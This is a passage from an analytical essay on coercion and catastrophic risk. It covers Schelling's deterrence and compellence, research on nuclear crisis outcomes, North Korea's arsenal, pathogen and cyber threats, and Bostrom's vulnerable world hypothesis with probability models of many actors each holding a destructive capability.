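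Relative power can change these limits. If the threatener could hold its own losses to one million with counterforce strikes and missile defence, its limit would rise to 1 per cent, and the target should give way first. The ability to kill more of the target's people would help less. Doubling the target's losses to 20 million would cut the target's limit to 0.25 per cent, which is still higher than the threatener's original 0.1 per cent.

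The threatener may also come back with more demands. If *p* is 1 per cent, two concessions that are each as bad as 50,000 deaths are together as bad as refusing once. A government that expects a third demand does better to refuse the first, provided that one refusal ends the demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares a single act of extortion to bargaining over gains from trade, since both parties do better with a payment than with the threatened harm, but notes that in practice the signal to others can matter too. A government that gives in to one blackmailer may attract several more, which is a greater danger when many actors hold the same weapon.

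A known policy of never giving in to threats could protect a government from most of them, because a threatener who expects to gain nothing has little reason to take the risk. But the government has to keep to the policy the first time it is threatened. A leader who has promised never to give in may still choose to lose a province rather than accept a real chance of losing ten million people.

### Why it is easier to stop than to compel

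In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of his book, Schelling distinguished two uses of threats. Deterrence means threatening someone to keep them from acting. He coined "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act or give something up.

He explained the difference with two cars. If one driver parks across a road, the other has to decide whether to crash into him. The parked driver needs to do nothing more. But to make the parked driver move, the other has to drive at him too fast to stop in time, while still leaving him a chance to get out of the way. The threatener has to start something dangerous to both of them and set a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the threat.

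Deterrence also makes the assurance simpler. Every day the enemy stays behind the border without being shot at confirms that he is safe there as long as he stays. A state that says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" also has to convince its enemy that it won't then ask for a second mile. Schelling thought it could hardly do so in advance without a long record of keeping its word.

A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works, nobody carries it out. Compellence often requires the threatener to inflict harm until the target complies, so the threatener must be able to tolerate inflicting it. In the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is. The captive keeps quiet, and the pirate's mate laughs, because a man with his throat cut cannot tell them anything.

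For these reasons, deterrence may require only a threshold level of destructive capability. To be deterred, an invader has to expect retaliation whose harm would outweigh its gains, and extra divisions do not help it if enough of the defender's weapons survive. A threatener that wants to compel a target usually needs more than a few missiles that can survive an attack. It has to be willing to take the first dangerous step over something the target already holds and probably values more. This is easier if the threatener is strong enough to limit the target's response, or if it cares more than the target about what is in dispute.

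Deterrence is vulnerable to what Schelling called salami tactics, in which an aggressor takes a disputed area a little at a time so that no single step is worth a war. A child told not to go into the water does the same when he dips his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading. A threat to destroy a city is hard to believe when the offence is a patrol crossing the border by a hundred metres. A state whose only weapons are a few nuclear missiles has no smaller response, so it may also need ordinary soldiers to stop the patrol.

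Compellence can succeed when the pressure is slow and requires little from the side applying it. In June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy, which France wanted to annex, and Charles de Gaulle's government said it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. France depended completely on those supplies, and the troops left. Truman exploited a very unequal relationship without destroying anything.

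### The evidence from crises and threats

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies of whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way, with seemingly opposite findings.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 52 dyads, each a nuclear state facing one nuclear opponent in a crisis. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional military strength and for how states get into crises. He also found some support for the idea that the political stakes affect the result. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which also covers 52 dyads, the superior state is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

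The political science blog Duck of Minerva summarises the mechanism he proposed. A state with a nuclear advantage is willing to run more risk than its opponent, so the opponent is less likely to expect it to back down. The same happened in the province example when the threatener could limit its own losses.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied compellent threats instead. They collected more than 200 threats that states had backed with military force between 1918 and 2001, and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from states without nuclear weapons. They argue that this is because a compellent threat works best if the threatener could seize what is in dispute anyway, or could carry out the threat without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing anything, and using them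 would have severe consequences for the state that did so.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Kroenig compared nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. A bigger arsenal could help in a crisis between nuclear states even if the average nuclear threat fails. The studies also count success differently, because a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, which does not count as compellence.

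The Cuban missile crisis shows how much depends on how researchers code outcomes. They could reasonably record either an American victory or a compromise, because the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, but Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Even a victory would be hard to credit to nuclear superiority alone, since the United States had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean as well as far more strategic weapons.

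With so few cases, a handful of such decisions can change the result. Kroenig's 52 dyads also amount to fewer than 52 independent cases, because each confrontation appears twice, once from each side, and some confrontations belong to the same crisis.

Another difficulty is that states choose when to make threats. A nuclear state may make bolder demands, so its threats fail more often even though its weapons help. Or a weak neighbour may give way before anybody threatens it, so the most effective threats never enter the data. Both studies used statistical corrections for this selection, but these cannot recover unrecorded events.

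The argument has continued since. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined the dispute in *Survivability Not Superiority* and, as their title suggests, emphasized whether weapons would survive. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that findings are inconsistent because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so the results depend on which cases researchers include and how they code them. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, also describes the statistical results as conflicting, and contrasts them with the historical literature, much of which finds little benefit in superiority. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines who starts crises, and its findings count against the view that the nuclear balance matters.

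Sechser and Fuhrmann probably have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether possessing nuclear weapons lets a state extract concessions, because they have many more cases and compare nuclear states with states that had no such weapons. Kroenig's result is a reason not to dismiss relative power when two nuclear states are already in a crisis. We can't learn much from either study about how often nuclear weapons deter, because when deterrence works best, no crisis or threat ever occurs.

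### What North Korea has deterred, and what it hasn't obtained

North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads in 2025, by a common estimate. The United States has about seventy times as many, and South Korea's economy is roughly sixty times larger than the North's. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of the arsenal and two fifths of the remaining warheads reached their targets, as in the earlier examples, North Korea could hit two cities. At a million deaths each, the toll would be two million, which is far short of ten million but far more than an American president would be likely to accept to overthrow Kim Jong Un. Deterrence may therefore begin well below the absolute threshold. If half the arsenal survived, ten warheads would reach their targets and the toll would rise to ten million.

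It is harder to say what North Korea's nuclear weapons have deterred. Nobody has invaded the country since the Korean War ended in 1953, but it did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. For those 53 years, its artillery near Seoul and its alliance with China must have provided much of the deterrence. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. North Korea also escaped retaliation for serious provocations before it had a bomb. In 1968 it captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* and held the crew for 11 months, until the United States signed an apology, which the American negotiator disowned at the signing.

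North Korea's arsenal probably matters most against the danger the Kim family fears most, an attempt to remove it by force. Iraq and Libya had no nuclear weapons when foreign powers attacked them in 2003 and 2011. President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, after it had tested intercontinental missiles, but did not attack. The arsenal may have deterred him, or he may have been bluffing.

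North Korea's arsenal has done much worse at winning concessions. American troops are still in South Korea. The United Nations tightened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017, while the North's weapons were improving fastest. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the main sanctions were lifted, and Trump refused.

Most of what North Korea has gained came from trade. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. In 2018 Trump met Kim and suspended some large military exercises while North Korea paused its tests. Since 2023 North Korea has supplied Russia with shells, and later with troops, in return for food, fuel and military help. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on strategy, advises using threats to deter and promises to compel, which roughly fits this record. The weapons did give North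 Korea something to trade, since nobody would have rewarded it for freezing a programme it did not have. But an offer to stop building weapons is much easier to believe than a threat to use them over sanctions, since using them would probably end the regime.

The United States has not done much better at compellence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes blackmail on both sides, with Washington pressing North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and Pyongyang hinting at a war that would spread to its neighbours. Neither says exactly what it would do. Decades of American superiority have not made North Korea disarm. From Kim's point of view, giving up the weapons would mean trusting the United States not to attack afterwards, which is close to the worst form of the second-mile problem.

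### Diseases and computer intrusions as threats

A nuclear state can prove its capability by testing a missile over the ocean. It can destroy one city and still threaten the others, and it can stop if the enemy gives in. Other means of destruction are much harder to use this way, even if they could kill as many people.

A group with a contagious agent has no safe way to demonstrate it. Releasing it could start the epidemic the group is threatening. Giving the target a sample could let its scientists start work on a vaccine months early, which would weaken the threat. The group cannot recall the agent after releasing it, so the target would then have no reason to comply. A government making the threat could vaccinate its own people in case the disease spread back to them, but others might well notice a mass vaccination against a disease that nobody has, and the pathogen could later change.

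These problems are less serious for deterrence. A regime that expects any invasion to destroy it might threaten to release a disease if one begins. It would not need to recall the agent or limit the harm, and it might not care much about the harm to its own people. The threat would still be hard to prove, and an enemy that found the laboratory could be tempted to attack at once.

Access to an enemy's computers tends to lose its value when the intruder reveals it. If a state announces that it can black out a rival's capital, the rival's engineers will start looking for the intrusion. The rival may ignore a vague claim, but the details that would make the claim convincing also show the engineers where to look. An intruder that keeps its access secret can still use it in a war, but it gains no leverage before then.

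Criminals get around this problem by doing the harm first. Ransomware locks a victim's files, and the attackers then sell the key. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million after such an attack. This works because the pressure continues until the victim pays, which Schelling said compellence often requires, and because many gangs take some care to restore data and protect their reputation. Payment doesn't always end the demands, however. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, a health payments company, paid $22 million, and another group then demanded more money for the same data. A state that had caused a continental blackout could try the same method, but the victims could treat the blackout as an act of war, and the state could not offer to reverse the damage to burned-out transformers.

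### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described an extreme case of the power to destroy in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that for perhaps $10 billion the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on Earth. It would bury the device out of the enemy's reach and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

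No defence would work against Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine, and nobody would have to decide to retaliate, which removes the usual doubt about whether a leader would go through with it. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine met most of these criteria, but it was not controllable. If deterrence failed even once, through a mistake or a mad subordinate, everyone would die. He thought this ruled the machine out, and he used the example to criticise people who judged a deterrent only by how frightening and automatic it was.

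The machine would also give its owner very little leverage beyond deterring a nuclear attack. Kahn imagined a version that would destroy the world as soon as the Soviet Union did anything on a list of forbidden acts. Suppose the list included keeping troops in Hungary after Friday. On Friday morning the owner would have a strong reason to switch the machine off, and if the Soviet leaders knew the owner could do so, they would wait. If the owner could not switch it off, the Soviet leaders might give way, but they might also not believe this, or fail to get the order to a distant garrison in time. The Soviet Union could also build a machine with its own list, and if one list forbade what the other required, neither government could prevent the world's destruction.

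Schelling imagined a very different case, in which a country could drop only one nuclear bomb a day. He compared this to guerrilla warfare on a massive scale. Each bomb would be horrifying, but after each one the victim would still have cities to save and the attacker could still stop. This power is less destructive than Kahn's machine but much more usable. McNamara had a similar aim in 1962, when he proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should target military forces and avoid attacking Soviet cities. As long as those cities were standing, the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare American ones.

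### Attackers with nothing to demand

All of this assumes that the attacker wants something other than the destruction, and some attackers do not. A small religious group may believe that the world has to end, as some of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders seem to have believed, and an individual may want to kill as many people as possible along with himself. Such an attacker has no use for leverage and may give no warning, since a warning would only help the victims.

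In the formula for concessions, *p* and *r* are then equal. The attack is as likely after the target complies as after it refuses, so no concession is worth making, however large *L* is. A government that mistakes such an attacker for a blackmailer could waste the last weeks before the attack negotiating instead of searching for the weapon or distributing respirators.

Threatening retaliation does not help either. Schelling remarked that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, which has nothing to lose. Much the same is true of an attacker who expects and wants to die. If the attacker wants a wider war, the threat of retaliation could even encourage the attack, particularly if the attacker can make it look like someone else's.

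Some people around such an attacker may still want to live. A supplier can refuse to sell if he fears prison, and a recruit who joined for other reasons may go to the police. A state that might lend a group its laboratories has cities that other governments can threaten if they can trace the weapon. To stop the attacker itself, those governments have to keep the weapon out of its hands or have a defence that works.

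## When many actors hold a destructive capability

A government can closely watch a few hostile states and known groups, but not a million people. If each of those people could kill ten million others, one of them probably would. Bostrom examined this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

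### Easy nukes

When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to make a bomb. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers that nuclear bombs can be made from materials such as glass and batteries. He would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced the American government to close every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the secret was, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would find it for themselves. The government could confiscate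 glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors give up electricity and glass, and the authorities enforce the ban with informers, raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

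### What the hypothesis claims

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

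The default condition has three features, all present in the world today. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Global governance is also limited, so states cannot reliably solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

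Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Of today's 8.2 billion people, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion, or roughly 120 catastrophes of ten million deaths each. A technology could therefore give many people the ability to kill ten million without making the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

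### Many weak actors, or a few tempted states

In a type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same team could spend the year making a disease that would kill billions after a single release, he expects that somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. His "easy nukes" scenario falls in between. No single person could destroy hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people might each destroy one without coordinating.

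In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower can then have a secure second-strike force, and whichever attacks first survives relatively unharmed. The critical risk, in Ellsberg's terms, is now so low that even a government that doesn't want war has reason to strike first if it slightly fears an attack. Bostrom also imagines a world where countries gain from nuclear aggression, perhaps because new technology has made land or raw materials much more valuable.

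The two types need different remedies because the motives behind them are so different. Only someone with very unusual values would release a disease to kill billions, so the danger comes from how many people could do it. Ordinary motives such as self-preservation are enough to lead a state to launch a safe first strike, so even two holders are dangerous. Relative strength still matters in a first strike, because a state that can hide its weapons better than its rival can find them removes much of the rival's temptation to attack.

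Bostrom describes two other types. In type 2b, a great many people each do something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons, and the harm adds up to devastation, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In type 0, a technology with a hidden risk causes devastation by accident.

### The chance that somebody uses it

Suppose *n* actors hold a capability, each has a probability *p* of using it in a given year, and one use is enough for a catastrophe. If they act independently, the chance that none of them uses it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

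1 − (1 − p)^n

| Holders | Chance that each uses it in a year | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance of at least one use in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 99% |
| 9 | 1% | 9% | 60% |
| 10,000 | one in a million | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion | 0.1% | 1% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. A million people, each ten thousand times less likely to attack than one of those states, would together be about seven times more dangerous than all nine states combined.

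The formula depends on *n*, the number of holders, and *p*, the chance that each one uses the capability, but not on how strong anybody is. Once a holder is over an absolute threshold, being stronger or weaker than others does not in itself change how much risk it adds. A graduate student with a one in a thousand chance of using the capability adds a thousand times as much risk as a superpower with a one in a million chance. The victims' armies matter only if they can reduce *n* by keeping the capability from people, or reduce *p* by deterring holders who want to live.

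If the holders differ, each needs its own *p*, and a few of them may account for nearly all the danger. An average *p* of one in a million across a million people gives a yearly risk of 63 per cent if all of them are equally likely to attack, but 100 per cent if one certainly will and the rest never will.

The assumption that actors decide independently affects the risk even more than these differences do. If either all nine states used their weapons or none did, the yearly risk would be 1 per cent instead of 9. For the million individuals, it would fall from 63 per cent to one in a million. Nuclear states do react to one another, and a single crisis may account for much of the risk from several of them. Lone attackers in different countries have fewer links to one another, so the assumption is probably more accurate for them.

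When a catastrophe takes several attacks, links between attackers increase the risk. Suppose each attack kills a million people, ten attacks in one year make a catastrophe, and there is one attack a year on average. If the attacks are independent, ten or more will fall in the same year about once every nine million years. If attackers imitate one another, so that ten attacks happen together once a decade and none happen in between, there is a catastrophe every ten years, even though the average is the same. Bostrom expects some imitation, because everyone would know about the method after its first use.

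### Where the probabilities could come from

The nine nuclear states have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used one in war since August 1945. If each state had an independent 1 per cent chance of using one each year, the probability of going this long without use would be under 1 per cent. An annual chance below about 0.6 per cent per state fits the record better, and would put the combined risk from all nine today below about 5 per cent a year.

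The record does not show how much lower the true probability of nuclear war is. Bostrom cites an estimate, drawn from near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability has always been very low.

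There is no such record for individuals, because hardly anyone has yet been able to kill millions alone. Airline pilots give a rough comparison, since each of them could kill hundreds of people. Investigators have blamed pilots for deliberately causing perhaps half a dozen airliner crashes since 1980. If the world had about 200,000 airline pilots on average over that time, that is somewhat less than one deliberate crash per million pilots per year. Presumably fewer people would kill millions than would kill a planeload, which would make *p* lower than this rate. But airlines screen their pilots, and a person who wants to commit mass murder may learn a skill for that purpose, so *p* could also be higher.

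Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilisation. That would be over 8,200 people worldwide, but he gives no data for this estimate, and people with the motive may not have the ability. If one person in a thousand had the necessary ability, and ability were unrelated to motive, about eight people would have both.

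People can also cause destruction without malice, through misjudgment or by accident. In a note, Bostrom mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning people each decide separately whether to do something unwise, such as publishing a weapon design, and the one who most underestimates the danger may decide for everyone. Many researchers believe that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a strain kept in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that anyone started it deliberately.

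### A model of how long civilisations last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. He writes *E* for the number of holders and *P* for the yearly probability that each one acts. The chance of surviving *y* years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. Sotos puts *E* at about two for nuclear weapons, counting only the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how large *E* could become with biotechnology, he searched a medical database for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million different author names, nearly 180,000 of them on at least five articles.

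If a new discovery gave all 180,000 of these people the power to end civilisation, the median lifetime would be about four years at a *P* of one in a million, 39 years at one in ten million and 3,900 years at one in a billion. Sotos calculates that a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of holders, *E*, grows by 1 per cent a year. He also thinks governments should plan for risks much smaller than one half. With 10,000 holders and a *P* of one in ten million, the median is 700 years, but the risk reaches 1 per cent after ten years.

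These numbers assume that everyone who has written such a paper could make and deliver a weapon. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms today, and the failures of past biological programmes suggest that many of the authors he counts could not make a weapon from a published method. *E* includes only holders who can both make and deliver a weapon, so the main dispute is over its size. His model also assumes that the first attack always succeeds.

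An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, shows how much the choice of endpoint matters. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that killed half the population on average. He found that the population would take 8,000 years to fall below 4,000. The same assumptions imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so the species presumably lasts that long only because the first few attacks leave hardly anyone to carry out more.

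Sotos suggests that his model could explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. After 80 times the median lifetime, only one civilisation in 10^24 would survive. The explanation holds only if all civilisations have the same *E* and *P*. If one in a thousand reduced *P* to zero, those civilisations would survive this danger indefinitely.

The same problem affects forecasts for Earth. Sotos argues that a spread in the values of *P* always makes survival less likely than the average suggests. That is correct if some holders are more dangerous than others, but not if we are unsure about a value they all share. Suppose there are a million holders, and *P* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million for all of them. The average is still one in a million, but the risk is 43 per cent instead of 63 over one year, and about 50 per cent instead of nearly 100 over ten years.

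### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to small groups. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that nobody had shown him a data series in which guns, germs and hacking let fewer people do more damage, though people often warn of such a trend. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that one person working alone could kill no more people in 2012 than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. Sandberg found nuclear weapons about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

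Kelly's claim goes too far. A gunman in Las Vegas killed about 60 people in 2017, most of them in roughly ten minutes, which nobody could have done with a musket. But arsonists could kill a crowd in a theatre long before modern weapons, so the number of people one attacker can kill has grown less than the musket comparison suggests. Cost per death is also a poor guide to who can use a weapon, because somebody who steals a weapon or copies a file does not pay what it cost to develop.

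Destructive capability could jump suddenly even without a trend. A data series ending in 1932 would have given no sign of nuclear weapons. But Hanson is right that this makes the hypothesis hard to test, and that people can use extreme scenarios to justify bad policy. He thinks people should look as hard for unfamiliar dangers of stronger government as Bostrom looks for its unfamiliar benefits.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues from history that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defense. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of the world's population, vary enormously from year to year but show almost no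 long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons changed from swords to missiles. He suggests that this is because every attacker also has to defend itself. An invading state has to hold what it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that helps attackers may leave each side's position much the same.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) replies that conflict deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence, which differs from one pair of opponents to another. A strong defence can increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. O'Keefe thinks changes in territory would be a better measure, and he sees a clear trend in them. Four countries now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

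He also argues that a temporary advantage may be all an attacker needs, since a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror has trouble defending itself a century later.

O'Keefe's other evidence is weaker. He notes that wars killing more than 0.1 per cent of the world's population do not appear in the data before 1600 but occur several times a century afterwards. A reader replied that this might reflect the size of wars more than the power of weapons. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the local population but hardly affected the global death rate, because the rest of the world was not fighting in it. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point.

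Tabarrok's data on war deaths are even weaker evidence about type 1. Most of those deaths came from fighting between organised armies, whose commanders usually wanted to survive. A lone attacker who releases a disease does not have to hold territory or defend anything afterwards, so Tabarrok's reason for stability does not apply. His point about cheaper genome sequencing is more relevant, because it shows that progress in a field does not necessarily give amateurs a weapon quickly.

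Stability could also come from defenders spending more as they have more to lose. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than its carriers are worth, so it will not just let them be destroyed. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which the attacker improves while the defender does nothing. But the argument holds only if the navy can have a countermeasure ready in time, and it can't once an attacker has crossed an absolute threshold.

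Some writers think this puts too much weight on technology. An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the American National Defense University, describes a constantly shifting balance between attack and defence, driven by social, economic and political changes and never by technology alone. On this view, peace depends mainly on alliances, treaties and the ability to reassure a rival. Better defences can even do harm, since a state that has protected its own people against a disease has less reason not to release it.

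The argument is strong for type 2a. Bostrom himself says a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But treaties don't bind a lone attacker, and diplomats can't reassure someone no government knows about. Statecraft helps with type 1 mostly by getting governments to cooperate on policing and defence.

War on the Rocks has warned that past attempts to forecast changes in the balance often failed. Their failure is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a black ball, and equally a reason to prepare without waiting for a forecast.

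### Policing everybody and governing every state

Bostrom considers four general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better preventive policing and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and he expects little from changing motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because there could easily be far more attackers than are needed to cause a catastrophe. If an average of ten people a year would attack and one attack is enough, halving that number reduces the yearly risk from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent.

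He therefore turns to policing for type 1. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

If one person a year would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts to keep the risk near 1 per cent per century. They would also have to avoid arresting too many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and the software used to find them classifies 99 per cent of both plotters and innocent people correctly. It would flag about 8,100 plotters and 82 million innocent people, or around 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after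 the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require the software to flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

One badly policed country would be enough to make the system fail, so Bostrom thinks some type-1 vulnerabilities also require global governance. Global governance is the main remedy for type 2a. A world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. He notes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a single dominant superpower could do this too. The remedy would then depend on relative power, even though the danger does not.

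The history of nuclear weapons gives little reason to expect states to agree on such an authority. By Bostrom's estimate, they have spent well over $10 trillion on the weapons, and decades of effort have brought only limited disarmament. States did protect the ozone layer, but giving up certain chemicals was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a nuclear arsenal would be.

Critics mainly fear that mass surveillance and world government would produce a tyranny. Some overstate what Bostrom recommends. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if something like a single malicious release could kill billions. Bostrom also says he has not weighed all the arguments against surveillance and world government. But he argues for considering developing the capacity for surveillance in advance, because a dangerous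 discovery might leave only days to respond, and he admits that this would mean building "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use.

Those safeguards would have to last as long as the system did. A global surveillance system is itself a dangerous capability, with one holder. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a tyrant gains control of it, the chance over a century is 63 per cent. The system is also meant to make organised resistance nearly impossible. Tabarrok (2022) argued, in the essay on which the reader commented, that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk and could even increase it.

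Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create the attackers it is supposed to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, and repression doesn't explain every attacker, since Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a free and prosperous democracy. But the effect could matter without being universal. If surveillance stopped nine in ten attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, just as many attackers would succeed as without it.

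Ćirković would rather survey possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the "black balls", those that could destroy civilisation, and avoid developing them. Some forecasting of this kind seems sensible, but a detailed survey of ways to destroy civilisation would help anyone who wanted to do it.

The case for universal surveillance is therefore weak at present. It would be much stronger if somebody had found an easy way to kill a billion people and no defence were possible, but nobody has shown that either is true.

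### Fewer holders or better protection

Narrower measures could reduce the number of actors with a destructive capability without requiring surveillance of everybody. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Governments could also check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers' identities. Limits on who may use the most capable AI models are based on similar reasoning.

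These measures can greatly reduce the risk while a technology is still difficult. If each holder has a one in a million chance of attacking in a given year, reducing the number of holders from a million to 10,000 cuts the yearly risk of an attack from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Screening the remaining 10,000 could lower it further. But attackers can look for a country with laxer rules, and current controls focus on dangerous samples, although information is becoming the greater concern. The number of holders also tends to rise again as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Access limits cannot keep people from ingredients they already have, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example.

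Protection works even when nobody knows who the attackers are. If the air in a city's buildings is clean enough to stop an epidemic, it does so however many people are able to start one. A defence that keeps every attack below ten million deaths removes the absolute threshold, at least for that kind of attack. Protection also requires no informers and gives a future tyrant very little to misuse.

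Sotos doubts that defences could keep up, because an attacker might be able to choose from many possible diseases, and the victims would have to produce and distribute a different remedy for each one in time. This is a serious objection to relying on vaccines, but a much weaker one to relying on respirators and clean air, which work against many airborne infections, including unidentified ones. No comparable defence exists against a nuclear explosion in a city, so if easy nukes had been possible, protection would have achieved little.

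Where a broad defence is possible but will take years to build, restricting access to the destructive capability can lower the chance of a catastrophe before the defence is ready. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first if possible. If the defence takes ten years to build, a catastrophe in that time is almost certain with a million holders, but the chance is about 10 per cent with 10,000. In the latter case, each year saved in building the defence lowers the chance by nearly one percentage point.

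## Capability thresholds for AI systems

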